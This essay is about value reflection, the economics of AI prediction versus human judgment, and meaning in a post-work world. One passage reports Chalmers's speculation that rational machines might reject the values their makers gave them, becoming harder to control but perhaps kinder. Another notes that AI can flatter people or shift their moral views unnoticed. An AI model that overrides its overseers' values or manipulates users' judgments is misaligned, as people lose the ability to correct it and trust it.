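Carlsmith had been inclined to think that he should value whatever an idealised version of himself would value. His essay explains why he came to doubt this. A version of him with anything like full information would need an enormous mind, so he imagines one with a brain the size of a galaxy and calls it "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain why in terms Carlsmith would understand, though he mentions abstract jazz. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him gravely that this would be a terrible mistake.

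Galaxy Joe may have discovered something valuable, or his thinking may have gone wrong. To tell which, Carlsmith would need to know which ways of changing a mind improve it. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Once converted, he would regard reading it as a revelation, but he might be just as grateful if he had been brainwashed.

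Someone choosing a method of reflection could use their present standards, but they may be torn between methods or favour a bad one. They could instead use the standards they would have after reflecting well, but then they need to know what reflecting well is. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to settle the matter by using the best one.

Joe could perhaps change in small steps, letting each slightly wiser version of himself choose the next improvement. This seems much safer than becoming galaxy Joe all at once, but it has the same weakness as Parfit's chains of connection, because every version might approve of the next and the first might still be horrified by the last.

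Carlsmith concludes that our imaginary selves can't settle what we should value unless we choose to let them. He still thinks they are worth consulting and that they might agree on a lot. For example, he says it seems unlikely that many of his possible selves would devote themselves to eating as many bricks as they can.

### Hume, Kant and superintelligence

Galaxy Joe's strangeness would be less worrying if better thinking reliably led to better values. Chalmers contrasts two views on this in his 2010 paper on the singularity. One, which he takes from Hume, is that a mind could have any values however intelligent and rational it was, as on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The other, which he takes from Kant, is that some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational being would also be fully moral.

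If Hume is right, what minds want after an intelligence explosion should depend heavily on what they wanted before it. Chalmers thinks enhanced or uploaded people would probably keep their basic human values, while a machine that cared only about scientific progress would have no reason to keep people around. If Kant is right, and intelligence brings rationality with it, we might get a "morality explosion" as well. Machines might then reject whatever foolish values their makers had given them, which would make them harder to control but perhaps kinder than anyone had intended.

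Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He notes that a Kantian's idea of rationality may already have morality built into it, in which case a brilliant engineer could lack rationality in that sense. But he also points out that the Humean picture assumes a mind that keeps its goals separate from its reasoning. Programmers can build such minds, but it isn't obvious that human minds work this way.

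An article from Oxford University Press (2015) defends the Humean forecast, suggesting that it is ridiculous to expect machines designed to make paperclips, win at chess or comfort lonely people to end up with the same goals. A Kantian would answer that their goals differ only at the start. The article's better point is that Kant's reasoning applies to agents with conscious goals and plans, and a machine might be very good at producing particular results without having any.

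Agreement among people would not settle the dispute, since a Humean could explain it by our shared biology. Agreement among minds with separate origins would be more informative. Today's AI models don't provide much of a test, because they learned from human writing. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that there would be either broad agreement among humans, aliens and AIs or almost none. They find the popular middle position, that people would agree with one another but not with AIs, less plausible than it looks, because they doubt that human nature is specific enough to lead people to exactly the same values.

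### Three things convergence would need

Moorhouse and MacAskill think reflection would lead people to a very good future only if it produced agreement that was widespread among people with power, accurate, and motivating. Agreement is accurate if people agree on the right view. It is motivating if they want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, and would change course if they learned they had been wrong. Someone devoted to fighting poverty who would carry on even after discovering a more important cause doesn't meet this last condition.

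There is a serious case that longer reflection would lead people towards the same values. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and AI could help them find out who is right. It could also point out errors in their reasoning that they would recognise at once. Bostrom has suggested that our best philosophers, like dogs walking on their hind legs, can only just manage an activity they are unsuited to. If so, their failure to agree is poor evidence about whether better thinkers would agree. Surveys also suggest that as different countries have grown richer, their values have shifted in similar directions.

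The estate tax experiment by Kuziemko and colleagues fits the first part of this case, since learning who pays the tax changed some people's minds. Factual mistakes explain some disagreement, but the experiment can't show how much would remain if people had every relevant fact.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think today's agreement is a poor guide to whether people would agree after longer reflection. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. People who want a life of pure bliss and people who want to achieve things can both vote for more hospitals, but they may disagree once everyone is healthy. Some agreement comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

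People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who set out from the same spot can't be far apart after ten metres, but they can be after a hundred miles. If every step is the same length and goes in a random direction, two walkers will typically be about 4.5 steps apart after 10 steps each, and about 45 after 1,000.

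The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers together. If both walkers covered a tenth of their remaining distance to the same landmark before each random step, they would typically stay about three steps apart, however long they walked. So even a fairly weak pull could keep people's values close together over millions of years of reflection, though it is hard to say what that pull would be.

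Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that people are more likely to converge on the same values if moral realism is correct, but they expect the true moral view to strike most people as weird, even alien. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate those who hold them, people might choose not to learn what the true view is, as some would rather not hear how much they ought to give to charity. If moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate, people might accept that they ought to give more and still not do it.

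One kind of realism avoids this problem. On this view, goodness is a quality of certain experiences, and anyone who has one of them is inclined to see that it is good. People would then have a reason to agree that didn't depend on argument or upbringing. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in this view but don't think anyone should be confident of it. The best experiences might also be ones that no one could have while remaining human.

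If there were no moral truth, people would have only their own starting points and their own ways of reflecting, and all the problems Carlsmith raises would return. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even two people who had both become classical utilitarians, wanting as much happiness as possible, could still disagree about which experiences were happiest and what kind of brain or computer should have them. In an earlier essay, they argue that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. If so, such disagreements would matter a great deal. Someone who would be satisfied with a world free of poverty and disease could be far more optimistic, because people with very different values could agree on that goal.

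People may also decline to follow their own conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying a birthday present for his partner. He suspects that after countless years of ethical reflection, he could no longer justify putting his partner before strangers. Most people in his position would surely still buy the present. Wealth doesn't seem to make much difference either. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly estimate that billionaires give away about 6 per cent of what their fortunes could earn in a year.

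### Trading instead of agreeing

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in a future where only some people find the right view and care about acting on it. They would count even one person in a million, weighted by power, as a meaningful share. This minority might get most of what it wanted through trade, without anyone having to change their final goals, just as a rich enthusiast could buy most of the Roman coins with Julius Caesar's head on them because he wants them more than their owners do. If most people wanted a pleasant life in the Milky Way, they might gladly leave the other galaxies to a few utilitarians who wanted to fill them with happy beings.

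Trade works best when people want different things. Two groups that each wanted every galaxy for the worship of a different god would have little to offer each other. Both could probably do better by bargaining with an environmentalist. Reflection might therefore make trade harder if it led more people to want as much as possible of whatever they valued.

Arguments of this kind have made MacAskill more hopeful. He once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average be worth less than 1 per cent of what it could be, and he now puts the figure at 5 to 10 per cent. These are personal guesses, and they depend on many people having the power to bargain. A dictator, or a majority that banned whatever it disliked, could exclude the few who had found the right view. Threats could do even more damage. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of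 them unless those who do care hand over their resources. AI might help people make binding agreements not to make such threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure everyone would sign.

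## Why cheap analysis could make judgments of value scarce

People with different values can trade only if they know what they want. Machines may soon do most of the other work of making decisions, such as forecasting outcomes and comparing options. Several economists think this will make knowing what one wants more valuable, but there is an older argument that people will instead neglect to work out what they want.

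The older argument comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. According to *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary from the Social Science Research Council, his 1976 book distinguished deciding, a kind of computation that programmers can eventually automate, from choosing, which depends on judgment that can take account of emotions and other things outside mathematics. Weizenbaum accepted that AI might be possible but thought computers should never make important decisions, because they would always lack compassion and wisdom.

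*Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of University of St Andrews notes on Weizenbaum's book of the same name, retells his story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think moral objections were enough, so they suggested using landmines on a large scale instead. Weizenbaum called this way of thinking the "imperialism of instrumental reason". In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he wrote that computers had "merely reinforced and amplified" older pressures on people to see society as a rational system and themselves as machines. If he was right, easy calculation may lead people to ask only the questions they can answer by calculating.

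### A model of prediction and judgment

When something gets cheaper, people usually want more of whatever they use with it and less of whatever it replaces. Cheaper flights to an island bring more guests to its hotels and draw passengers away from its ferries. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) gives the example of the spreadsheet, which replaced the recalculating bookkeepers did by hand and made accountants far more productive.

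Agrawal and colleagues argued that the AI of the time was a technology for prediction, by which they meant using known information to generate new information. In their model, judgment is working out what an action would be worth in each situation that might arise. For example, a program can estimate how likely it is that a card payment is fraudulent, but the bank still has to work out how much it would lose by turning away an honest customer or by paying a thief. They assumed that a person has to spend time and effort discovering the utility of each outcome, whereas in Savage's theory she already has one for every outcome.

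Suppose a woman's cousin offers to let her take over his hotel. Staying in her present job is worth 0 to her. The hotel will be busy if a new railway line opens, which is 50 per cent likely, and quiet if it doesn't. She has never run a hotel and doesn't know whether she would enjoy running either kind. Each kind is equally likely to be worth 10 or −12 to her, and whether she would like one is independent of whether she would like the other.

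Without more information, she stays in her job, because the hotel would be worth −1 to her on average. A perfect forecast about the railway doesn't change her decision. If she learns that the hotel will be busy, it is still equally likely to be worth 10 or −12 to her, so she still turns it down.

Now suppose that by thinking it over she can work out exactly how she would feel, at no cost. There are four equally likely answers:

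| What she finds she would like | Average payoff without a forecast | Average payoff with a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of hotel | 10 | 10 |
| Only a busy hotel | 0 | 5 |
| Only a quiet hotel | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | 5 |

If she would like only a busy hotel, taking this one without a forecast is still worth −1 on average. A forecast lets her take it when the railway is coming and refuse it otherwise.

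The forecast is worth nothing to her until she knows what she wants, and 2.5 once she does. Her judgment is worth 2.5 without the forecast and 5 with it. If railway forecasts were once expensive and are now free, good judgment has doubled in value to her.

The forecast would be just as useless with other payoffs, because the two kinds of hotel look the same to her until she has thought about them. Most people know more about themselves than she does. Someone who already suspected that she would be miserable in an empty hotel would benefit from the forecast without further thought. The example therefore exaggerates how much the value of prediction depends on judgment, though prediction and judgment would still be worth more together for most people in her position.

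### Which kinds of judgment gain value

Agrawal and colleagues found that the value of a forecast depends on how long thinking takes. A forecast helps a slow thinker partly because it shows her which of two questions to think about. A fast thinker can settle both in advance, so she needs the forecast less. Past a certain point, getting better at judging makes the forecast less valuable to her, so judgment and forecasts become substitutes.

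We can see this in the hotel example by adding 12 to every payoff, so that delay always reduces what she gets. If thinking through each question reduces her eventual payoff by 30 per cent, she won't bother, and the forecast is worth nothing. The forecast is worth 1.6 if the reduction is 20 per cent and about 2.7 if it is 3 per cent, but only 2.5 if there is no reduction. The decline in this example is small and affects only people who find it very easy to work out what they want.

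A larger exception appears in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), which separates the ability to spot hidden opportunities from the ability to spot hidden costs. Suppose the woman now knows that a busy hotel would be worth 10 to her and a quiet one −12. She might notice a disused ballroom where she could put on concerts if there were enough guests, which would make a busy hotel worth 22. Or she might realise that a busy hotel would take up her evenings and force her to leave her choir, which would make it worth −2.

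Without a forecast, she was going to stay in her job. Noticing the ballroom changes her mind, since the hotel is now worth 5 on average, but remembering the choir only confirms her decision. With a perfect forecast, she was already going to take the hotel if it would be busy, so noticing the ballroom doesn't change her decision, but remembering the choir saves her from a mistake. Better forecasts therefore make spotting drawbacks more valuable and spotting attractions less valuable. This result depends on her being cautious when she has no forecast, as Agrawal and colleagues assume in their model.

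They also considered people with many decisions to make. Someone who tries to oversee every decision will judge each one less well, so it can be best to leave the less important ones to a machine, even where her own judgment would have improved the result. This is a much more sensible reason for giving up a choice than the ones that worried Weizenbaum, but it could still lead a person to give up a great many choices.

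Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, study computers and AI as tools for thinking. They distinguish payoff judgment, which is knowing what to do in a given situation, from opportunity judgment, which is noticing that something could be improved. In a simple version of their model, a designer looks for ways to improve a product and finds one with probability γ each time. She makes each improvement she finds and looks again, stopping when she can't find another. If each improvement is worth *M*, the expected total value of her improvements is γ*M*/(1 − γ).

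A designer who finds an improvement half the time will make one on average before a search fails. A designer who succeeds 80 per cent of the time will make four, and one who succeeds 90 per cent of the time will make nine. If new software adds 1 to the value of every improvement, it adds 1 to the first designer's total, 4 to the second's and 9 to the third's. In this model, a better tool always makes opportunity judgment more valuable.

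Payoff judgment doesn't always become more valuable, because people make less effort when they have a good tool. Suppose a doctor uses AI to diagnose her patients. Knowing how to treat what she finds becomes more valuable if her diagnoses become more accurate, but less valuable if she relies on the tool so heavily that they become less accurate. Even then, she may still be glad of the time she saves.

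There is some evidence for the general pattern. Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment in which Roldán-Monés gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. The tool mainly helped weaker debaters to be clearer, while stronger debaters became more credible and better at refuting their opponents. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the tool replaced skill in expressing ideas clearly and made judgment more valuable. But the experiment did not measure judgment separately, and refuting an argument might equally count as a skill.

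In these models, "judgment" covers several different abilities. A doctor who knows which drug treats an infection is using medical knowledge, and a designer who sees that a hinge will break is using technical skill. The woman with the hotel and a patient deciding whether a longer life is worth a painful treatment are instead working out what they want. Evidence that machines have or lack one kind of judgment may be of little use in assessing the others.

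### Machines that choose experiments

The 2018 model assumes that only humans can judge. Agrawal and colleagues defended this by saying that AI could not work out a person's utility function, except in simple experiments in closed environments. But they accepted that programmers could build people's judgments into a machine for situations that come up often. They thought machines might also handle the rarest situations, where no one can do better than follow a rule of thumb. People would deal with the cases in between.

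Many people still believe that taste is beyond machines. Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026) reported in April that some AI optimists and some critics share this view. Anthropic had just described its newest model as "more tasteful". A spokesperson explained that the model's work was closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great. Taste in this sense is a prediction about what other people will value.

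Choosing experiments is a harder test. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested AI models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. At least two experts attempted each problem. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI wrote and ran the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single processor.

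Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, so it could reach the same result in less than half the computing time. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it was above 1. The average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

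Choosing the next experiment is close to what Agrawal and colleagues mean by opportunity judgment. Their 2025 model includes machines that judge, but they assume that people fix the machine's judgment in advance and that it is never better than a person's. A small disadvantage grows with each round. If a designer finds an improvement 80 per cent of the time, she makes four on average before her first failure. A machine that is nine-tenths as good finds one 72 per cent of the time and makes only about 2.6. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better tools could make full automation less attractive, because the tools add to the person's advantage.

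By the same formula, a machine with slightly better judgment than the designer's would make more improvements than she does. If it found an improvement 88 per cent of the time, it would make about 7.3, nearly twice as many. Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest that AI already has the advantage in some kinds of research, so better tools may make people's judgment less valuable in those fields.

However, the models in TasteVal did not have to decide what was worth achieving. Each problem came with a goal and a score, and the model could check its score after an experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four problems, this drop was not statistically significant. The experts also never attempted the problems with the scoring method hidden, so their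 efficiency might have fallen as much.

Because the score was missing, Opus 5.0 built its own tests, often using public data that matched its guess about what the hidden test contained. This was at least a modest attempt to infer from incomplete evidence what someone else wants, as a machine would have to do for the woman with the hotel.

TasteVal also did not measure whether AI can pick problems worth solving, as mathematicians do when they decide which conjectures deserve years of their time. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to measuring this. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to say which proposal in each pair is better. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77 per cent of the time, and the best model tested, Fable 5, scored 60 per cent. But the answers came from researchers' own preferences, so a model with better taste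 than theirs would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. The benchmark can measure how well a model predicts what these researchers value, but it can't show whether they value the right things.

### Machines that help people know their own minds

The woman needs to know what she would like herself, so knowing what researchers generally prefer would not help her much. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, argue that AI could help people work out their own preferences. They take the term "reflective equilibrium" from the philosopher John Rawls and use it for the choice a person would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time. This is far less demanding than the full-information theories that Sobel criticised, because the person doesn't have to live every possible life first.

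Ludwig and colleagues want to move away from "nudges", such as enrolling all employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. A nudge pushes everyone in the same direction, but some people may have good reasons to save less, such as wanting to visit their ageing parents while they can. A scheme called Save More Tomorrow instead offered employees a conversation with an adviser, and 286 of the 315 approached were interested. Of those who met the adviser, 28 per cent agreed to save more at once, 56 per cent chose to start with their next pay rise, and 16 per cent chose not to increase their savings. An AI could offer such conversations to everyone, explaining confusing terms, supplying forecasts and pointing out common mistakes, such as spending more on a failing project because one has already spent so much.

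Ludwig and colleagues also imagine an AI helping a mother choose a school. She may have trouble saying what she wants, or she may be wrong about it. Learning her preferences from her past choices would be risky, because some may have been mistakes, and a machine that predicts her mistakes accurately may encourage her to repeat them. They admit that an algorithm would need better theories of human behaviour to tell her preferences from her mistakes.

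It would also be hard to know whether the AI had succeeded. Ludwig and colleagues suggest presenting the same decision in new ways and seeing whether the person changes her mind. If she doesn't, she may have reached reflective equilibrium. They call this test imperfect, and a stubborn person would pass it without reflecting. The young doctor torn between the island and the laboratory might also pass it, whichever job she had tried first.

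In *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"*, Abhishek Nagaraj (2025) doubts that a choice that survives reflection today will survive decades of experience. He also warns that AI can flatter people or speak with so much authority that people stop reflecting, and that its designers can influence which considerations seem important. This concern is serious because chatbots have shifted people's moral judgments without their noticing.

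Nagaraj tested the proposal in a simulation in which AI agents chose between a practical car and a luxury one. A general reminder about practicality did not correct an agent biased towards luxury, but a prompt to reflect on its own values did. He calls this a "finger exercise", and it is weak evidence about people. The researchers knew which car suited the biased agent's values because they had designed it, but nobody has that knowledge about the mother choosing a school.

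### The hotel with a machine that judges

Suppose a machine can now predict whether the woman would enjoy the hotel, as well as whether it will be busy. If its predictions about her enjoyment are right four times in five, taking the hotel when it predicts she would enjoy it is worth 5.6 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12). It predicts this half the time, and otherwise she stays in her job, so these predictions are worth 2.8. If she could judge perfectly for herself whether she would enjoy the hotel, the total would rise to 5, a gain of 2.2.

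| Help she has | Payoff without her own judgment | Payoff with it | Value of her judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Perfect forecast | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Forecast, and a machine that judges correctly 80% of the time | 2.8 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Forecast, and a machine that judges correctly 90% of the time | 3.9 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Forecast, and a machine that always judges correctly | 5 | 5 | 0 |

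Easy access to forecasts doubles the value of the decision-maker's judgment, but a machine that judges correctly four times in five makes her judgment worth less than it was before she had any help. This can happen even if the machine is no better than she is at judging what she values.

Agrawal and colleagues foresaw something like this in their second 2018 paper. Whenever a person overrules a machine because she has noticed a hidden drawback, the machine gets an example to learn from, and with enough examples prediction can replace her judgment. They thought learning would be difficult where events are rare or people keep their data private, and that workers might sabotage the training of their replacements. Most people take over a hotel at most once, but a machine could learn from the records of thousands who have done it. It could learn about parenthood in the same way.

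In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) expect differences in judgment to become more important as AI improves, but they add that more sophisticated AI may change which kinds of judgment are scarce. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recall a 2017 talk in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman doubted that people could do much that computers would not eventually be able to do. He expected machines to become much better than people at predicting emotions.

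A machine can predict what someone would like only if there is already an answer to find. There may be no such answer for the doctor, because what she would like depends on where she starts. She could ask a machine to pick for her, or toss a coin, but no calculation from her present preferences would settle the choice. Part of Weizenbaum's distinction therefore still holds, though for a different reason from his, since the difficulty would remain even if the machine had the compassion and wisdom he thought it would lack.

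People may also want to choose for themselves even when a machine could choose equally well. Nagaraj cites research suggesting that people value a result more, and regret it less, when they feel the decision was theirs. This could keep human judgment valuable for a long time, just as handmade furniture has stayed valuable even though factories make good furniture. But the users who asked Claude for moral verdicts show that people don't always want to decide for themselves.

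### What the price of judgment leaves out

Even if machines never learn to judge, the economic argument doesn't show that people would come to want different things. In the model, what the woman would like is fixed from the start, and thinking only reveals it. She might come to care about hotels while thinking about them, as Callard's student comes to care about music, but nothing in the model would cause this.

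A forecast could also lead her to think less about what she wants. Suppose thinking takes no effort. Without a forecast, she should first ask herself whether she would like a busy hotel. If not, she can stop, because she will stay in her job whatever she thinks of a quiet one. If so, she has to consider the quiet one too. On average, she answers one and a half questions. With a forecast, she answers only one, about the hotel she would actually get. Her judgment is worth twice as much, but she does less of it and learns less about herself. When thinking takes a lot of effort, a forecast can have the opposite effect, by making it worth her while to think at all.

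The price of a judgment also depends on how much money or happiness is at stake in the decision. Someone who can calculate exactly how much a bank loses by refusing honest customers may earn a high salary and still find the work pointless. Nobody will pay a father who cooks on Sundays to decide whom he wants at his table. He cared about the answer before any economist could have priced it, though cheap analysis might give him more time to think about it or a better idea of who would come.

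## What is left to aim at when machines can reach any stated goal

If machines supplied labour as well as analysis, and perhaps judgment, people might face the question Vinge asked in 1998 about what to do once every goal they can state and measure is attainable.

In reply to the physicist Michael Nielsen, Vinge conceded that some clear goals would stay out of reach. Nielsen had given some good counterexamples. Anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so such signals are very probably impossible. Quantum mechanics rules out a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, and even modest versions of it would take far too much time and memory.

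Everyday goals can be unattainable too. In the podcast interview *The path to utopia* (Clearer Thinking, 2024), Bostrom describes two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. However rich everyone gets, at least one of them will be disappointed. But such goals don't give people much to do. People can't copy an unknown quantum state any more than machines can, and the billionaire with the smaller yacht can only have his machines build a bigger one.

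Damien Broderick, who wrote a book about the singularity, had little patience with people who doubted that endless life would be worth living. He called asking what we would do with our freedom a "compliant slave's self-defeating question", since the only answer was whatever we wished. He admitted that some people would waste their time on squabbles and routine, and that others would kill themselves rather than live forever. But he expected most to take up things they now lack the time or nerve for, such as learning the violin in middle age. He thought many would enjoy the progress of science, "if only as an informed spectator".

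People left as spectators are a problem for Broderick. A woman who has spent her career finding things out may not be content to read about what machines have found. She wanted to be useful, and being free to do whatever she wishes does not give her that.

### How a goal can outlive the work

Suppose a woman's small son has asthma, and she wants him to breathe easily. Because the treatments are imperfect, she keeps a diary of his attacks, argues with specialists and raises money for research. If a machine cures him overnight, she still wants him to breathe easily, and now he does. But the diary is useless, and her son no longer depends on her to notice when he is getting worse. She still has the same final goal, but it has stopped being a purpose because it no longer guides anything she does.

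A parent whose child recovers will be delighted, and today she can then turn to other things, such as her job or her neglected garden. In the world Vinge imagined, machines would have dealt with those as well. Bostrom compares the things we have to do, like earning the rent and brushing our teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together and gives it a shape. He asks what would happen to our souls if we no longer had to do these things.

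How much people would lose depends on what they want. A sick boy's mother wants him cured, and it doesn't matter to her who does it. A man who wants to swim the English Channel has to do it himself. Machines could carry him across, or rebuild his body so that the swim was easy, but neither is what he had in mind. A father who cooks lunch on Sundays needs other people, because he wants his children to come and to be glad they came. A machine could cook the lunch and fetch the children, but if it also drugged them into enjoying his company, he would not have got what he wanted.

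Many goals combine more than one desire. A scientist working on malaria wants the disease gone, and she would also like to be the one who got rid of it. When a machine eliminates it first, she may be sincerely glad and still feel robbed, and she might only then realize that she had wanted both things.

### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that people have built superintelligent machines safely and put them to good use. They then live in what he calls a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom separates two problems. "Shallow redundancy" is the loss of paid work. Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy hobbies, art, nature and conversation could largely solve it. "Deep redundancy" extends to the things people do for themselves.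 Tiny robots could exercise our bodies while we slept, and machines could edit a new language into our brains. A woman who jogs to keep her heart healthy could then stop, and even one who loves running would have less reason to go out in the rain.

According to The Independent, Bostrom's answer is what he calls "five rings of defence". The most basic is pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because the drugs they know about are so squalid. He then adds richer experiences, such as contemplating something beautiful or understanding a difficult truth. People could also do things for their own sake, and they could give themselves artificial purposes by adopting an arbitrary goal and limiting how they may reach it. Golfers, for example, could get the ball into the hole much faster by carrying it, but they want to use a club.

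Bostrom's last layer is other people. If Anna wants Ben himself to do something, and Ben cares about what Anna wants, no machine can do it for him. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, gave the example of a wedding speech. A machine might write a better one, but the couple could fairly be disappointed that their friend hadn't thought about them. Traditions can work similarly, since a congregation that sent robots to perform its rituals would not have kept those rituals up.

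Bostrom also suspects that people have reasons for acting that they hardly notice now because more urgent needs obscure them. Once nobody was in pain or danger, they might care more about honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. This is plausible for people who already care a little about such things, but someone who has never cared about his ancestors may not start just because he has more time.

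*Book Review*, a post about *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls some of these solutions "a little gimmicky". For example, one person could promise to be sad unless another climbed Everest, so that the climb would make a real difference to somebody. The objection is fair when people invent a need to keep each other busy. It is weaker against the wedding speech, because the couple would want to hear from their friend even if nobody were short of purposes.

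The reviewer also doubts that sport would survive. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, a computer could tell a weightlifter exactly how much she would lift in two years, and there would be little point in holding the contest. If athletes could redesign their bodies, it would be hard to say what counted as cheating. People still play Go although machines have beaten them for years, so they can enjoy a game without being the best at it. Knowing the result in advance would probably do more damage than being outplayed by machines. Bostrom briefly suggests setting aside places where the machines would not help, so that climbing Everest could still be dangerous. The reviewer likes this idea best, but wonders what should happen when a climber in a crevasse changes his mind and shouts for help.

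None of this would satisfy someone who thinks a meaningful life has to do some good. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life requires people to orient themselves towards what is good in a way that produces something of value. If machines produced everything of value, human lives would fall short. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good things around us, which people in his utopia could do better than we can. Hammerton replies that Bostrom has offered one plausible theory of meaning without defending it against its rivals. Nor does Bostrom explain how to weigh a loss of meaning against an enormous gain in pleasure, which we would need to know before deciding whether the exchange was worth it.

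Bostrom seems right that a person in his utopia could be as kind as anyone alive today, though she would have fewer chances to show it. Similarly, a guest who sits and chats is lazy if others are washing up, but not if the dishes are already clean. This is less consolation to the malaria scientist, who wanted to make a difference to the disease as well as to be the sort of person who would.

### A life of games

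The philosopher John Danaher would welcome the end of paid work, which he thinks is bad for most people most of the time, but he worries more about what else the same machines would take over. *Automation and Utopia* (Danaher, 2019) lists five threats to human flourishing. Machines could block human achievement, make the world harder to understand, monopolise our attention, undermine our autonomy and make us passive recipients of benefits. The threats to achievement and agency are the closest to Vinge's question, because machines would still pose them even if they never deceived or distracted anyone.

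One remedy would be to merge with the machines so that human effort still mattered. Danaher thinks this is risky, might not be possible in time, and could draw people back into work, which he wants them to leave. He prefers that people withdraw into a life largely of games, friends and family, and let machines produce wealth, discover truths and relieve suffering.

*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) takes its definition of a game from *The Grasshopper* by the philosopher Bernard Suits. A game has an arbitrary goal, such as getting a ball into a hole, and rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it. The players willingly accept these obstacles. Suits argued that if machines did everything productive, people would have nothing left to do but play, and that this would be the best life we could hope for.

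Danaher adds that a game must be trivial, meaning that winning it serves no higher purpose. Without this condition, a pointless office job might count as a game, even though someone who loses the job may be unable to pay the rent. Even in a trivial game, the players' friendships, skills and disappointments can be real.

The philosopher Christopher Yorke objects that Suits doesn't tell us what these wonderful games would be like. Suits wanted people to start inventing them now, but it is hard to design a game for someone whose abilities and interests we can't imagine. This is a reason to doubt that we can picture the utopia in detail, but it doesn't show that the people living there would be bored.

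Danaher's most persuasive argument is about craft. A furniture-maker can spend a lifetime learning to work wood well, but the need to sell furniture often forces him to lower his standards. Factories already make tables more cheaply than he can, so his craft is partly a game. If he didn't need the money, he could do it properly. Danaher also defends idleness, because people who don't need to please an employer can more easily live as they choose.

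Usefulness can help a craft as well as distort it, though. Someone who builds footbridges has to think about old people crossing them in icy weather, and much of her skill lies in getting this right. If she built one as a game and nobody had to cross it, she would have to decide for herself how much the ice mattered.

Ober and Tasioulas make a more fundamental objection in *Work, Play, Reality* (2024). They define achievement as the valuable use of our powers to meet a difficult challenge for a worthwhile end. They argue that getting a ball into a hole isn't a worthwhile end, so most people could not replace what they get from nursing or teaching by becoming good at golf. They add that factory workers who kick a ball about at lunchtime are mainly having fun, which is different from achieving something.

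Danaher had already answered the complaint that such a life would be poorer. He replied that there are many human goods, which we can't easily rank, and that we may have no right to keep doing the important things ourselves. If self-driving cars were much safer, it would be wrong to insist on driving, and the same could eventually be true of nursing. But this would only show that nurses should step aside for their patients' sake, and they might still lose something that a game like golf could not replace.

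### Being worse and being unnecessary

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a task doesn't become meaningless because an AI could do it better. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, and they don't seem to mind. Amodei enjoys trying to get faster at cycling up a mountain, although plenty of people are faster than he is. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people could still spend years on a very difficult project without pay.

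Amodei is surely right that people can find meaning in cycling without being the best at it. A village doctor is in a different position. She knows there are better doctors in the capital, but they are busy with their own patients, so the village still needs her. An AI that was better than any of them could see every patient in every village at once, and she would be unnecessary for the first time. Amodei accepts that people today can contribute without being the best, and that some of them find meaning in it. But his examples are mostly of things people do for fun, and they don't tell us how the doctor would feel about no longer being needed.

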